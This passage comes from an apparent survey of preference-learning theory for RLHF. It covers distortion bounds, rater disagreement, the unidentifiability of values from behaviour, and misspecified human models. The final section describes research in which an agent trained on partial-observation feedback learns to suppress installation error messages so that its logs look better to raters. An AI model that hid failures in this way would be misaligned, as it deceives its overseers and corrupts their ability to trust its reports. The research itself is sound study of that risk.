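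The proof also sets the utilities after the algorithm is fixed. A worst case of this kind shows that no guarantee is possible, but not how often training runs into anything like it. Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking is a natural compromise candidate, since it makes most answers longer but corrects a few. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose as a human labeller would. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the labeller was a language model, and because both answers were always correct, which left out the questions on which backtracking would have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

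Noiseless comparisons sound like a generous assumption, but they take away the information about strength that noisy choices carry. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for raters who follow a version of the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores:

P(A preferred to B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)).

Under this rule, a strategy worth 0.9 beats one worth 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, and so does a strategy worth 0.009 against one worth 0.001. The data therefore determine the ratios of utilities within each query but not how much the query matters. Because some queries may matter far more than others, the distortion can now be of order m instead of √m. The noiseless bound, by contrast, holds even if the utilities for each query add up to 1.

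This does not contradict the earlier results on Bradley–Terry noise, because the formula is the usual one with the reward set equal to log u. The free constant for each prompt is added to log u, so it multiplies the utility and changes what one prompt is worth relative to another. Whether raters' noise determines a trade-off between prompts therefore depends on whether the noise tracks differences in utility or ratios, and the comparisons look the same in both cases.

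### Disagreement between raters

The table would not change if its three columns stood for three people instead of three queries. Reward models normally receive pooled comparisons without the raters' names, so the rater's identity is a hidden variable. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the rater's identity and instructions, and passing influences on the rater's judgement.

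They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count when every pair is equally likely to be compared. An option's Borda count here is its average probability of winning against another option. For the three people in the table, A wins two thirds of its comparisons, C half and B one third. A therefore gets the highest fitted reward, and more data only makes this result more certain.

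The main example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant, compared with leaving it out, has a utility of 10 for the 20% of users who could receive it and −1 for everyone else. The average utility is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so mentioning it is the better choice. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them gives mentioning the grant a reward 1.4 lower than omitting it.

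In a fairly broad class of cases, rewards fitted to pooled comparisons still rank the options by average utility. They do so if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, with no odd gaps in the middle. The grant breaks this condition because a few people care about it enormously. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also construct a case in which a majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair, but the fitted rewards rank the options differently.

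Average utility is a debatable target. Borda count gives less weight than average utility to extreme likes and dislikes, which hurts low-income students in this example but could protect everyone else from a small group with strong but dangerous preferences. The problem is that developers who fit one reward model to pooled data use Borda count without deliberately choosing it.

The same thing happens when the hidden variable is the instruction given to raters. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of comparisons and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the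 combined one in 25%. They then trained a model that predicts a spread of scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end of that spread. This cut the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

### How much noise helps when people differ

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each person, in a given context, always picks the better option. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, let each person follow a Bradley–Terry model of their own. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β is the inverse of the temperature. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

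(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. This comes to 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

The proof again uses two situations that produce the same comparisons. Suppose β = 5 and just under 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, for an average of 50%. Everyone is indifferent among the ordinary answers, so those comparisons also split evenly, and the data don't reveal which answer is special. The special answer's average utility is 0.20, about 2.5 times the 0.08 of any other answer, but a method that has to guess among many answers will usually miss it.

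The loss comes from the curve of the Bradley–Terry formula. If the probability of a choice rose linearly with the difference in utility, the pooled percentages would give the difference in average utility directly. Because a choice probability cannot go above 100%, the curve flattens, and the minority's strong preference shifts the pooled percentages by less than ten times as much as the majority's weak one. When β is small, all differences fall on the nearly straight middle of the curve, and little is lost. As β grows, choices become more consistent and the bound grows without limit. In the classical theory, where voters never err, distortion is at least of order √m, even for randomised voting rules.

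Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. The method looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Standard RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model has a distortion between roughly β and order β². When the policy may move only a limited distance from the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In their example, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. RLHF ranks two other answers mainly by how they fare against the popular one, so when it has to choose between those two, it picks the worse one.

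*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to that mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers the starting model gives. It analyses RLHF with capped rewards and finds, in a representative range of settings, a distortion of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting model. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. Without a mismatch, RLHF achieves the best possible order, β. The paper, which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier one, does not change the lower bound for all methods, but it removes most of the case for thinking that disagreement alone makes RLHF much worse than its alternatives.

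### When comparisons are nearly as good as rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that an algorithm designed to learn from rewards can learn from comparisons instead, without needing more trials in its environment. It also needs human judgements, but their number depends on how complex the reward function is, not on how long the algorithm trains.

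The method places a translator between the algorithm and the rater. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the translator has the rater compare it many times with one fixed reference trajectory, then calculates the reward difference that would produce the observed percentage of wins. The translator also tracks all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. If they all give a new trajectory nearly the same reward, the translator supplies that reward without consulting the rater.

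Inferring a reward from a percentage requires a known choice rule whose slope is at least some α > 0 throughout the relevant range. This assumption separates the two sides. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that the best policy can be impossible to determine if the rule is unknown, even with only two candidate rules, or if the rule is a step function, as it is for raters who never err.

The inferred rewards also depend on the exact curve relating reward gaps to choice rates. In the earlier example, choice rates of 73% for A over B, 88% for B over C and 95% for A over C gave rewards of about 3, 2 and 0 under the Bradley–Terry model. With those rewards, B is better than a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, which is worth 1.8. But another rising curve might give the same choice rates for gaps of 1, 1.2 and 2.2. The rewards would then be 2.2, 1.2 and 0, and the gamble would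 be better than B because it would be worth 1.32.

The theorem also assumes a single reward function behind all the choices. In the population with the special answer, every comparison would split 50–50, so the translator would rate all answers as equally good. A small slope α can also require many human comparisons, because their number grows with 1/α². The Bradley–Terry curve flattens quickly, so this factor rises almost 900-fold if returns can differ by up to 5 instead of 1.

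Zhao and colleagues doubt that the noise in real judgements is so informative about preference strength, especially for reasoning tasks, and point out that developers cannot verify the noise model. Whitfill and Slocum observe that nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The two percentages are about the same, even though the medical choice matters more. Preference datasets also usually contain only one judgement per pair, so a reward model has to infer the percentage from similar pairs.

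### Asking about strength

If comparisons don't record the strength of a preference, developers can ask for it, most obviously as numerical scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ordinary regression on people's scores converges to the average utility of each option, with or without hidden context. Developers can also use scores alongside comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that reduces distortion to a constant, for any number of strategies m, by asking each voter a number of numerical questions proportional to (log m)². In their setting, a voter corresponds to a query.

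This works only if the scores have a stable meaning. Two raters may use the same scale differently, and the same rater may use it differently from day to day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found that removing the most inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Even a consistent rater who scores one response 5 and another 1 may not mean that the first is five times as good.

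Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring strength of preference in money, by asking raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. If a dollar always has the same value to the rater, these amounts are differences in utility, and training on enough of them finds the best achievable model. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgements, none involving real payments, and reported that each judgement took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In 401 small tests, raters said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of cases, and training on plain comparisons did so in 83.3%.

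In full-scale training, the advantage of recording strength was narrower, and it appeared where the theory predicts. Training with strength produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for plain comparisons. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by what raters would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Plain comparisons did better on matters of style.

Money is a more convincing measure of one person's trade-offs across prompts than of trade-offs between people. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge this and aim to serve a single preference, the developer's. To make raters comparable, they divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which treats a person who cares intensely about everything like one who barely cares. Strength of preference can also be measured without money, by asking about gambles. Someone who is indifferent between B for certain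 and a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of C has placed B 60% of the way from C to A. This measures strength of preference on that person's own scale, but doesn't show how to compare two people.

Asking people how strongly they hold a preference also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that when each person's utility is a known weighted sum of known features, finding the policy with the highest total utility is a standard linear optimisation problem. But a person can shift that policy in their favour by overstating a preference. One of the rules they propose to counter this counts only which side each person favours on each query, so it discards strength again.

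Another option is to keep the comparisons and record something about who made them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, adapt Nash learning to systems that have data on each user's groups and can answer different groups differently. Their method achieves the optimal bound of Gölz and colleagues in every group at once, even when groups overlap. The loss nearly disappears in a group whose members share a favourite answer, provided the system is free to give it. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. Under ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28, meaning that the group's best fixed mix of coffees would have given it 28% more utility. That loss is noticeable but far smaller than in worst-case constructions. Under the new method,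 the average was 1.08.

Developers can also add the two anchor questions of *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, which identify both the average and the spread of an answer's perceived value if it is normally distributed. The earlier example with thresholds of 0 and 2 is one case of a general formula. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the two thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the positions on the standard normal curve that match the shares of judgements above each. Then

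spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and average = τ₁ + spread × z₁.

For each answer to each prompt, two equations determine two unknowns. The anchors therefore also fix the level of the reward for each prompt, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine. With unlimited data, the anchors would make the comparisons unnecessary, but in practice the method trains on both anchors and comparisons.

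Assuming a normal curve is restrictive when people fall into groups with different preferences. Mentioning the Pell Grant was worth 10 to a fifth of users and −1 to the rest. With thresholds at 0 and 5, the same 20% of judgements clear both, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. More thresholds would reveal the two groups but would require more questions about every answer. It is also unclear how consistently people can apply such thresholds. The experiments took their anchor labels from the scores of other reward models and of language models acting as judges. They show that the extra labels improve a reward model, but they did not test whether human raters would agree on where "good enough" begins.

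## Why values cannot be separated from mistakes by observation alone

Most of the positive results so far depend on a choice rule that the learner knows in advance. If the learner doesn't know the rule, no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any set of values the person might have. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this and argues that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

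### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a planner, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The person's skill, biases and forgetfulness all belong to the planner. If π is the policy the person follows, then

p(R) = π.

A choice rule such as Bradley–Terry serves as the planner when a rater can only pick one of two answers.

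The learner sees what the person does but never sees the planner p or the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the policy π completely, including what the person would do in every situation. The learner must then find the right pair (p, R) among all the pairs that produce π. Every reward function appears in at least one of these pairs, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Observation therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

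Take a person who eats cake whenever someone offers it.

| Explanation | Value of eating cake | How the person chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good choice | +1 | Takes the best option | Offer cake |
| Perverse choice | −1 | Takes the worst option | Keep cake away |
| Habit | Could be anything | Eats cake regardless of its value | Impossible to say |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour at every meal, so watching more meals cannot separate them. Data from other environments can reduce the ambiguities that remain when the choice rule is known, but they don't help here because a person could be perverse or habitual in those environments too.

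Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, raters pick the longer one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model with T = 1, a bonus of 0.5 for length accounts for this. The raters may value the extra length, or they may value only accuracy and mistake length for thoroughness. Both explanations give every comparison the same probability, so the comparisons alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters because a system will pad its answers only if it treats the preference for length as a value rather than a mistake.

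Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about manipulation. If people buy a product after an advertising system shows them manipulative adverts, the system may infer that they really like it. The purchases fit the theory that people stayed rational and the adverts gave them a new desire. They also fit the theory that the adverts made people act against values that had not changed.

The philosopher David Hume argued that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is, and Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of this. They also use a worst-case bound for corrupted rewards to show that any policy the system adopts could incur at least half of the greatest possible regret.

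### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

A natural objection is that the theorem matters little because it allows any planner whatsoever, and a sensible learner would discard a hypothesis as contrived as the perverse cake-eater. Scientists face a similar problem, since any set of measurements fits infinitely many laws of nature, and they deal with it by preferring simple laws.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three pairs that are simple by this standard and useless as accounts of what a person wants:

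- A greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
- An indifferent planner returns the person's policy regardless of reward. The reward is zero everywhere.

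*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* lists three possibilities among the simplest explanations of human behaviour: the person is perfectly rational, is perfectly anti-rational, or has no preferences at all.

To see why they are cheap, start with an arbitrary pair that produces the behaviour. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, and the instruction to do so takes only a few bits. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Now start with that shortest program and build one of the three pairs from it. The greedy pair needs the program, a rule that returns 1 if an action matches the program's output and 0 if it doesn't, and a search for the highest-scoring action. The anti-greedy pair needs two minus signs on top of that. The indifferent pair needs the program and a zero. Putting the two steps together,

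K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c₁ + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the small costs of these constructions. If a person's behaviour takes ten million bits to describe, each of the three pairs might take a few hundred more, and no rival can be more than slightly shorter than ten million.

The sign reversal used in the anti-greedy example also works on the true pair (p, R), the person's actual planner and reward function. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then does what p would do. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two reversals cancel, and its description is almost the same length. A system that chose this pair would work against everything the person values.

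### How much of this is proved

The three pairs certainly reproduce the behaviour. They are also provably close to the shortest possible, but only in programming languages where the constructions above are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if none of these operations adds more than c bits to the length of a pair, so the theorem assumes much of what a sceptic might question. It is easy to invent a language where the conclusion fails, such as one that writes the true pair as the single digit 0 and needs a billion digits for every other pair. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary ones do seem to qualify, since a sign change or a search for the largest number takes a line or two of code.

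Knowing that the true pair is close to the shortest isn't quite enough to identify it. A learner that uses simplicity as a prior typically halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. If the true pair were 20 bits shorter than its rivals, it would initially be about a million times more probable than each of them. But translating the descriptions into another language can easily change their lengths by 20 bits, so which pair the learner favored would depend on the language it used.

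A stronger conclusion requires the true pair to be substantially longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture informally. They argue that the true pair must contain a great deal of information about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce the size of that effect and specify how much of each price was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with themselves, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for extracting values from behaviour.

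These arguments are weaker than the theorem. They show that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the conjecture requires the pair to be more complicated than the behaviour. Similarly, a physicist could describe the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, or call the whole history an "initial condition" and add a law that does nothing. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics, because the ordinary laws are probably the shortest way to generate the history. If a real planner and a real reward were likewise the shortest way to generate human behaviour, the degenerate pairs would have no advantage. The best reason to doubt this is that evolution did not build brains by writing down a reward function and attaching a planner to it, so the shortest program for behaviour may well have no part that corresponds to "values".

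Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously solve the learner's problem. If running time is penalised as well as length, the indifferent pair is still fast, because it runs the person's policy only once. The greedy pair seems slower, because its planner has to run the whole policy once for each possible action to find out which one scores 1. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other two pairs can also be made fast if the planner may read the program that computes the reward, since it can then recognise the program's form and run the policy inside it directly. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a learner could then use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

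### Improving on the person

A system that only imitates people doesn't need to separate their values from their mistakes, because predicting π is enough, but a system that has to do better than they do must. In 2015, Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty as the "easy goal inference problem". The learner has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this simplified problem wide open.

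A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes along with everything else, so pursuing accuracy, the usual goal of machine learning, does not help. The part of the model that labels some behaviour as error lets a system improve on the person by identifying what to discard. Christiano writes that this error model "isn't an afterthought". Existing error models mostly add random noise to good choices. He expected an accurate one to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour, and thought that progress in cognitive science might show only that the question "wasn't well defined".

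This argument rests on a lack of progress, and Christiano allowed an exception for narrow tasks. People drive nearly rationally, and a simple model can capture their errors, so a system can learn what a driver wants. He doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company. Chatbot raters judge both kinds of task. A typing error in a short email is easy to recognise as a mistake, but a rater's approval of a plausible business plan may reflect good judgement or a failure to notice a flaw.

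### Adding assumptions about people

People work out what others want all the time, and *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* explains how this is consistent with the theorem. The theorem applies to people as well as to machines, so if people succeed, and often agree with one another, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Developers can build such assumptions into a learner. The theorem doesn't establish how many it needs, and a few might be enough.

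One assumption that could help separate values from mistakes is that people usually know what they value and report it sincerely. Under this assumption, a person who eats cake and says they wish they could stop is probably not choosing well. Their statements alone can't establish this, because the complete policy already includes their answer to every possible question, and a sufficiently perverse planner can explain "I like cake" like any other action. RLHF relies on the same assumption when it treats a rater's choice as a judgement of which answer is better. The assumption is reasonable, although people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

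Another approach is to learn a person's biases on tasks where the goal is known, then use them to infer the goal on tasks where it isn't. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this approach. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes her choices are good apart from random noise can't distinguish between two explanations: she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or she overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that attributes her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

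Shah and colleagues needed two assumptions. The first is that the person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who pursues a reward R well in every task behaves exactly like someone who pursues −R badly in every task. The second assumption is therefore either that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. When some rewards are known, the method trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward in each new task until the network reproduces what the person did.

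The experiments used simulated people in small navigation tasks. Some were overconfident about where a move would take them, some saw only nearby rewards, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one. Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it, even with access to known rewards. The Shah study therefore supports the idea in principle but shows that the 2019 version was not worth using. Better networks could change that, but the method would still depend on assumptions. For example, a researcher can tell volunteers to reach a flag and pay them for it, but must still assume that they are trying to reach it. Shah and colleagues also concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds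 of task.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, disputes the conclusion more directly. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she argues that behaviour can reveal a goal if the learner uses a better criterion than the simplicity of the pair. For a given set of beliefs about the world, each candidate goal U gets a score:

score(U) = K(simplest policy that does at least as well at U) − K(U).

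A candidate goal scores well if it takes few bits to state but many bits to specify a policy that achieves it as well as the observed behaviour does. Suppose a chess program's goal of winning takes 1,000 bits to state, and the shortest policy that plays as well takes 50,000. Winning scores the difference, 49,000. A reward for making exactly the moves the program made takes about 50,000 bits to state, as does the shortest policy that earns it, so it scores about zero. The hypothesis that the program has no preferences also scores about zero, because every policy then does equally well and the shortest is tiny. A goal of losing scores below zero, because a very short policy can lose at least as often as a strong program does.

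This excludes all three degenerate pairs, which simplicity could not do, by assuming that behaviour which achieves a simple goal unusually well is aimed at that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, and it closely resembles Shah and colleagues' assumption that people are nearly optimal. Kosoy has shown that the assumption can be very general and need not list individual human biases.

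It is less clear that the method would work on people. Kosoy expects it to identify a goal more or less perfectly only as the agent's score grows without limit. Such an agent is already optimal, so a system that learned its goal could not outperform the agent. For an ordinary agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the system gained by pursuing it better. She also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its goal up to minor differences, but a later note on the page marks the conjecture as false in its original form. Another flaw is that the score ignores running time. A short program can play superb chess by searching through every possible game, but its goal would score low because the program is short.

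A learner could also look at how a decision is made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only two particular cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. These are different decision procedures that lead to the same action, so a learner that could read Alice's procedure could tell which one she was following. But the learner would still need to know what the parts of the procedure represent. This is easy in a program with a variable labelled "probability of winning" but harder in a brain, where the variables are unlabelled.

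### When the choice rule is nearly right

In practice, learners assume a particular rule, such as Bradley–Terry, rather than considering every possible planner. The rule is wrong in some modest way, so it matters how much such an error can change the inferred reward. Theorists have studied this mainly for inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are actions instead of comparisons.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that a small error in the assumed rule for how people choose can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the rule by KL divergence, the average logarithm of how many times likelier a person's real choices are under the true rule than under the assumed one. For any dataset of continuous actions and any assumed rule, they construct a true rule that is as close to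 the assumed one as desired, in every situation and for every reward. The observed actions are the person's most likely ones under this true rule, but the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is still more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes what the person wants, from small numbers when θ is near 0 to large numbers when it is near 1. The learner sees one choice, 0.95, and infers that θ is near 1. But the learner's rule omits a quirk that makes people with θ below 0.001 a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny window around 0.95. If the window is a trillionth wide, the quirk affects only about one in a thousand of their choices, and the divergence between the learner's rule and the true rule is about 0.02. Yet the observed choice falls inside the window, so the best explanation under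 the true rule is that θ is near 0.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly on the observed data. They prove a much better result for rules that are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less popular cannot become popular again. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

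(2/c) × (average KL divergence between the true and assumed rules),

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens away from its best point. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound on the squared error is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. A better model of the person therefore brings a better guarantee, though halving the divergence reduces the bound on the typical error by only about 30%.

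For some biases, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. For example, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence for a person who is more short-sighted than the learner assumes. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.95, their bound is 100.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate them, which was an easy case because only one number was unknown. Its error fell steadily as its model of the players moved from a near-perfect pilot towards their real behaviour. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, and they warn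 that a developer who relies on the bound when its conditions don't hold could get catastrophically bad rewards without knowing it.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is more pessimistic and concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure an error in the reward. Hong and colleagues use the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be far apart and still rank all policies identically, as when one is a thousand times the other, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders. Their measure removes potential shaping and other changes that don't affect the ranking, rescales what is left, and gives a distance between 0 and 1, where 0 means the rankings are the same. They call an assumed rule ε-robust if the inferred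 reward is within ε of the true one whenever the rule explains the person's behaviour.

This standard is hard to meet because even a tiny systematic bias can reverse a ranking when the signal is weak. In the earlier example with T = 1, a reward gap of 0.02 led raters to pick A over B 50.5% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.5%, the learner infers that B is worth 0.02 more. The parameters barely change, but the ranking reverses and the distance is 1. This mistake is minor, but the same percentages also arise when A is worth 2 more and T = 100, and then the mistake is serious.

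Skalse and Abate also study errors in a rule's parameters, such as the discount factor. Suppose a person discounts at 0.95 per step and is indifferent between 1 point now and a reward 50 steps away. The later reward must be worth 13 points. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers 1.65 points, about an eighth of the true value, even though its discount factor is off by only 0.04.

A biased model can still be useful despite errors like this. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan compared different kinds of mistake in *Human irrationality* (2021), using randomly generated tasks and a driving simulation. Treating a systematically irrational person as merely noisy badly harmed inference. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong parameter did much better. Even a learner that assumed the wrong type of short-sightedness inferred rewards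 significantly better than one that assumed only noise.

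## Raters who see only part of what happened

Standard RLHF treats each choice as a comparison of two complete trajectories, but raters often see only part of each one. When a chatbot searches the web, for example, users rate its answer without seeing the pages it read. In an early OpenAI experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave it credit for a grasp when it was only in front of the ball.

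In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happened. They start from the assumptions under which comparisons determine the best policy and drop only the assumption that raters see everything.

### What standard training optimises

The rater receives an observation o, such as a log or a video, and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory s that might lie behind it. The belief can be any probability distribution, however poorly founded. The rater then judges the observation by its expected return under that belief:

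V(o) = sum over trajectories s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Choices between two observations, o₁ and o₂, follow the Bradley–Terry model, with V in place of the return.

A learner that assumes the rater saw everything inverts the formula as usual. This gives it V(o₁) − V(o₂), which it mistakes for the difference in return between the two underlying trajectories. With unlimited data it therefore assigns each trajectory the following return, up to a constant:

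G_obs(s) = V(O(s)),

where O(s) is what the rater sees when s happens. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the trajectories that policy π produces, when it should maximise the true average J(π). In other words, it selects the policy whose results look best to the rater. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

### A hidden error message

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally or add an instruction that suppresses error messages.

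The drivers are worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because people dislike not being told. Suppose r = 1 and the installation succeeds half the time, as in one of the paper's experiments.

If an installation fails with its errors suppressed, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. Suppose the rater thinks the two explanations are equally likely.

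| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA succeeds | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. With T = 1, the rater prefers the log with the hidden error to the one with the visible error 88% of the time. A rater who saw everything would prefer it 27% of the time.

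An agent that leaves errors visible gets an average reward of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, and the rater also estimates 3.5. An agent that suppresses errors gets an average reward of 3, but the rater estimates 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5. Standard RLHF therefore teaches the agent to suppress errors. This happens whenever the rater's suspicion, the probability they assign to a silent log concealing a failure, is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here.

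More suspicious raters do not always solve the problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater's suspicion is 90%. The agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1 point, but the rater values stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. A visible attempt at installing CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore favors an attempt that will probably fail, because the rater can see that the agent is not hiding anything.

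### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each trajectory, of which at most one can be above zero:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging the overestimation and underestimation errors over a policy's trajectories gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π), respectively. Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs, meaning that it looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return J.

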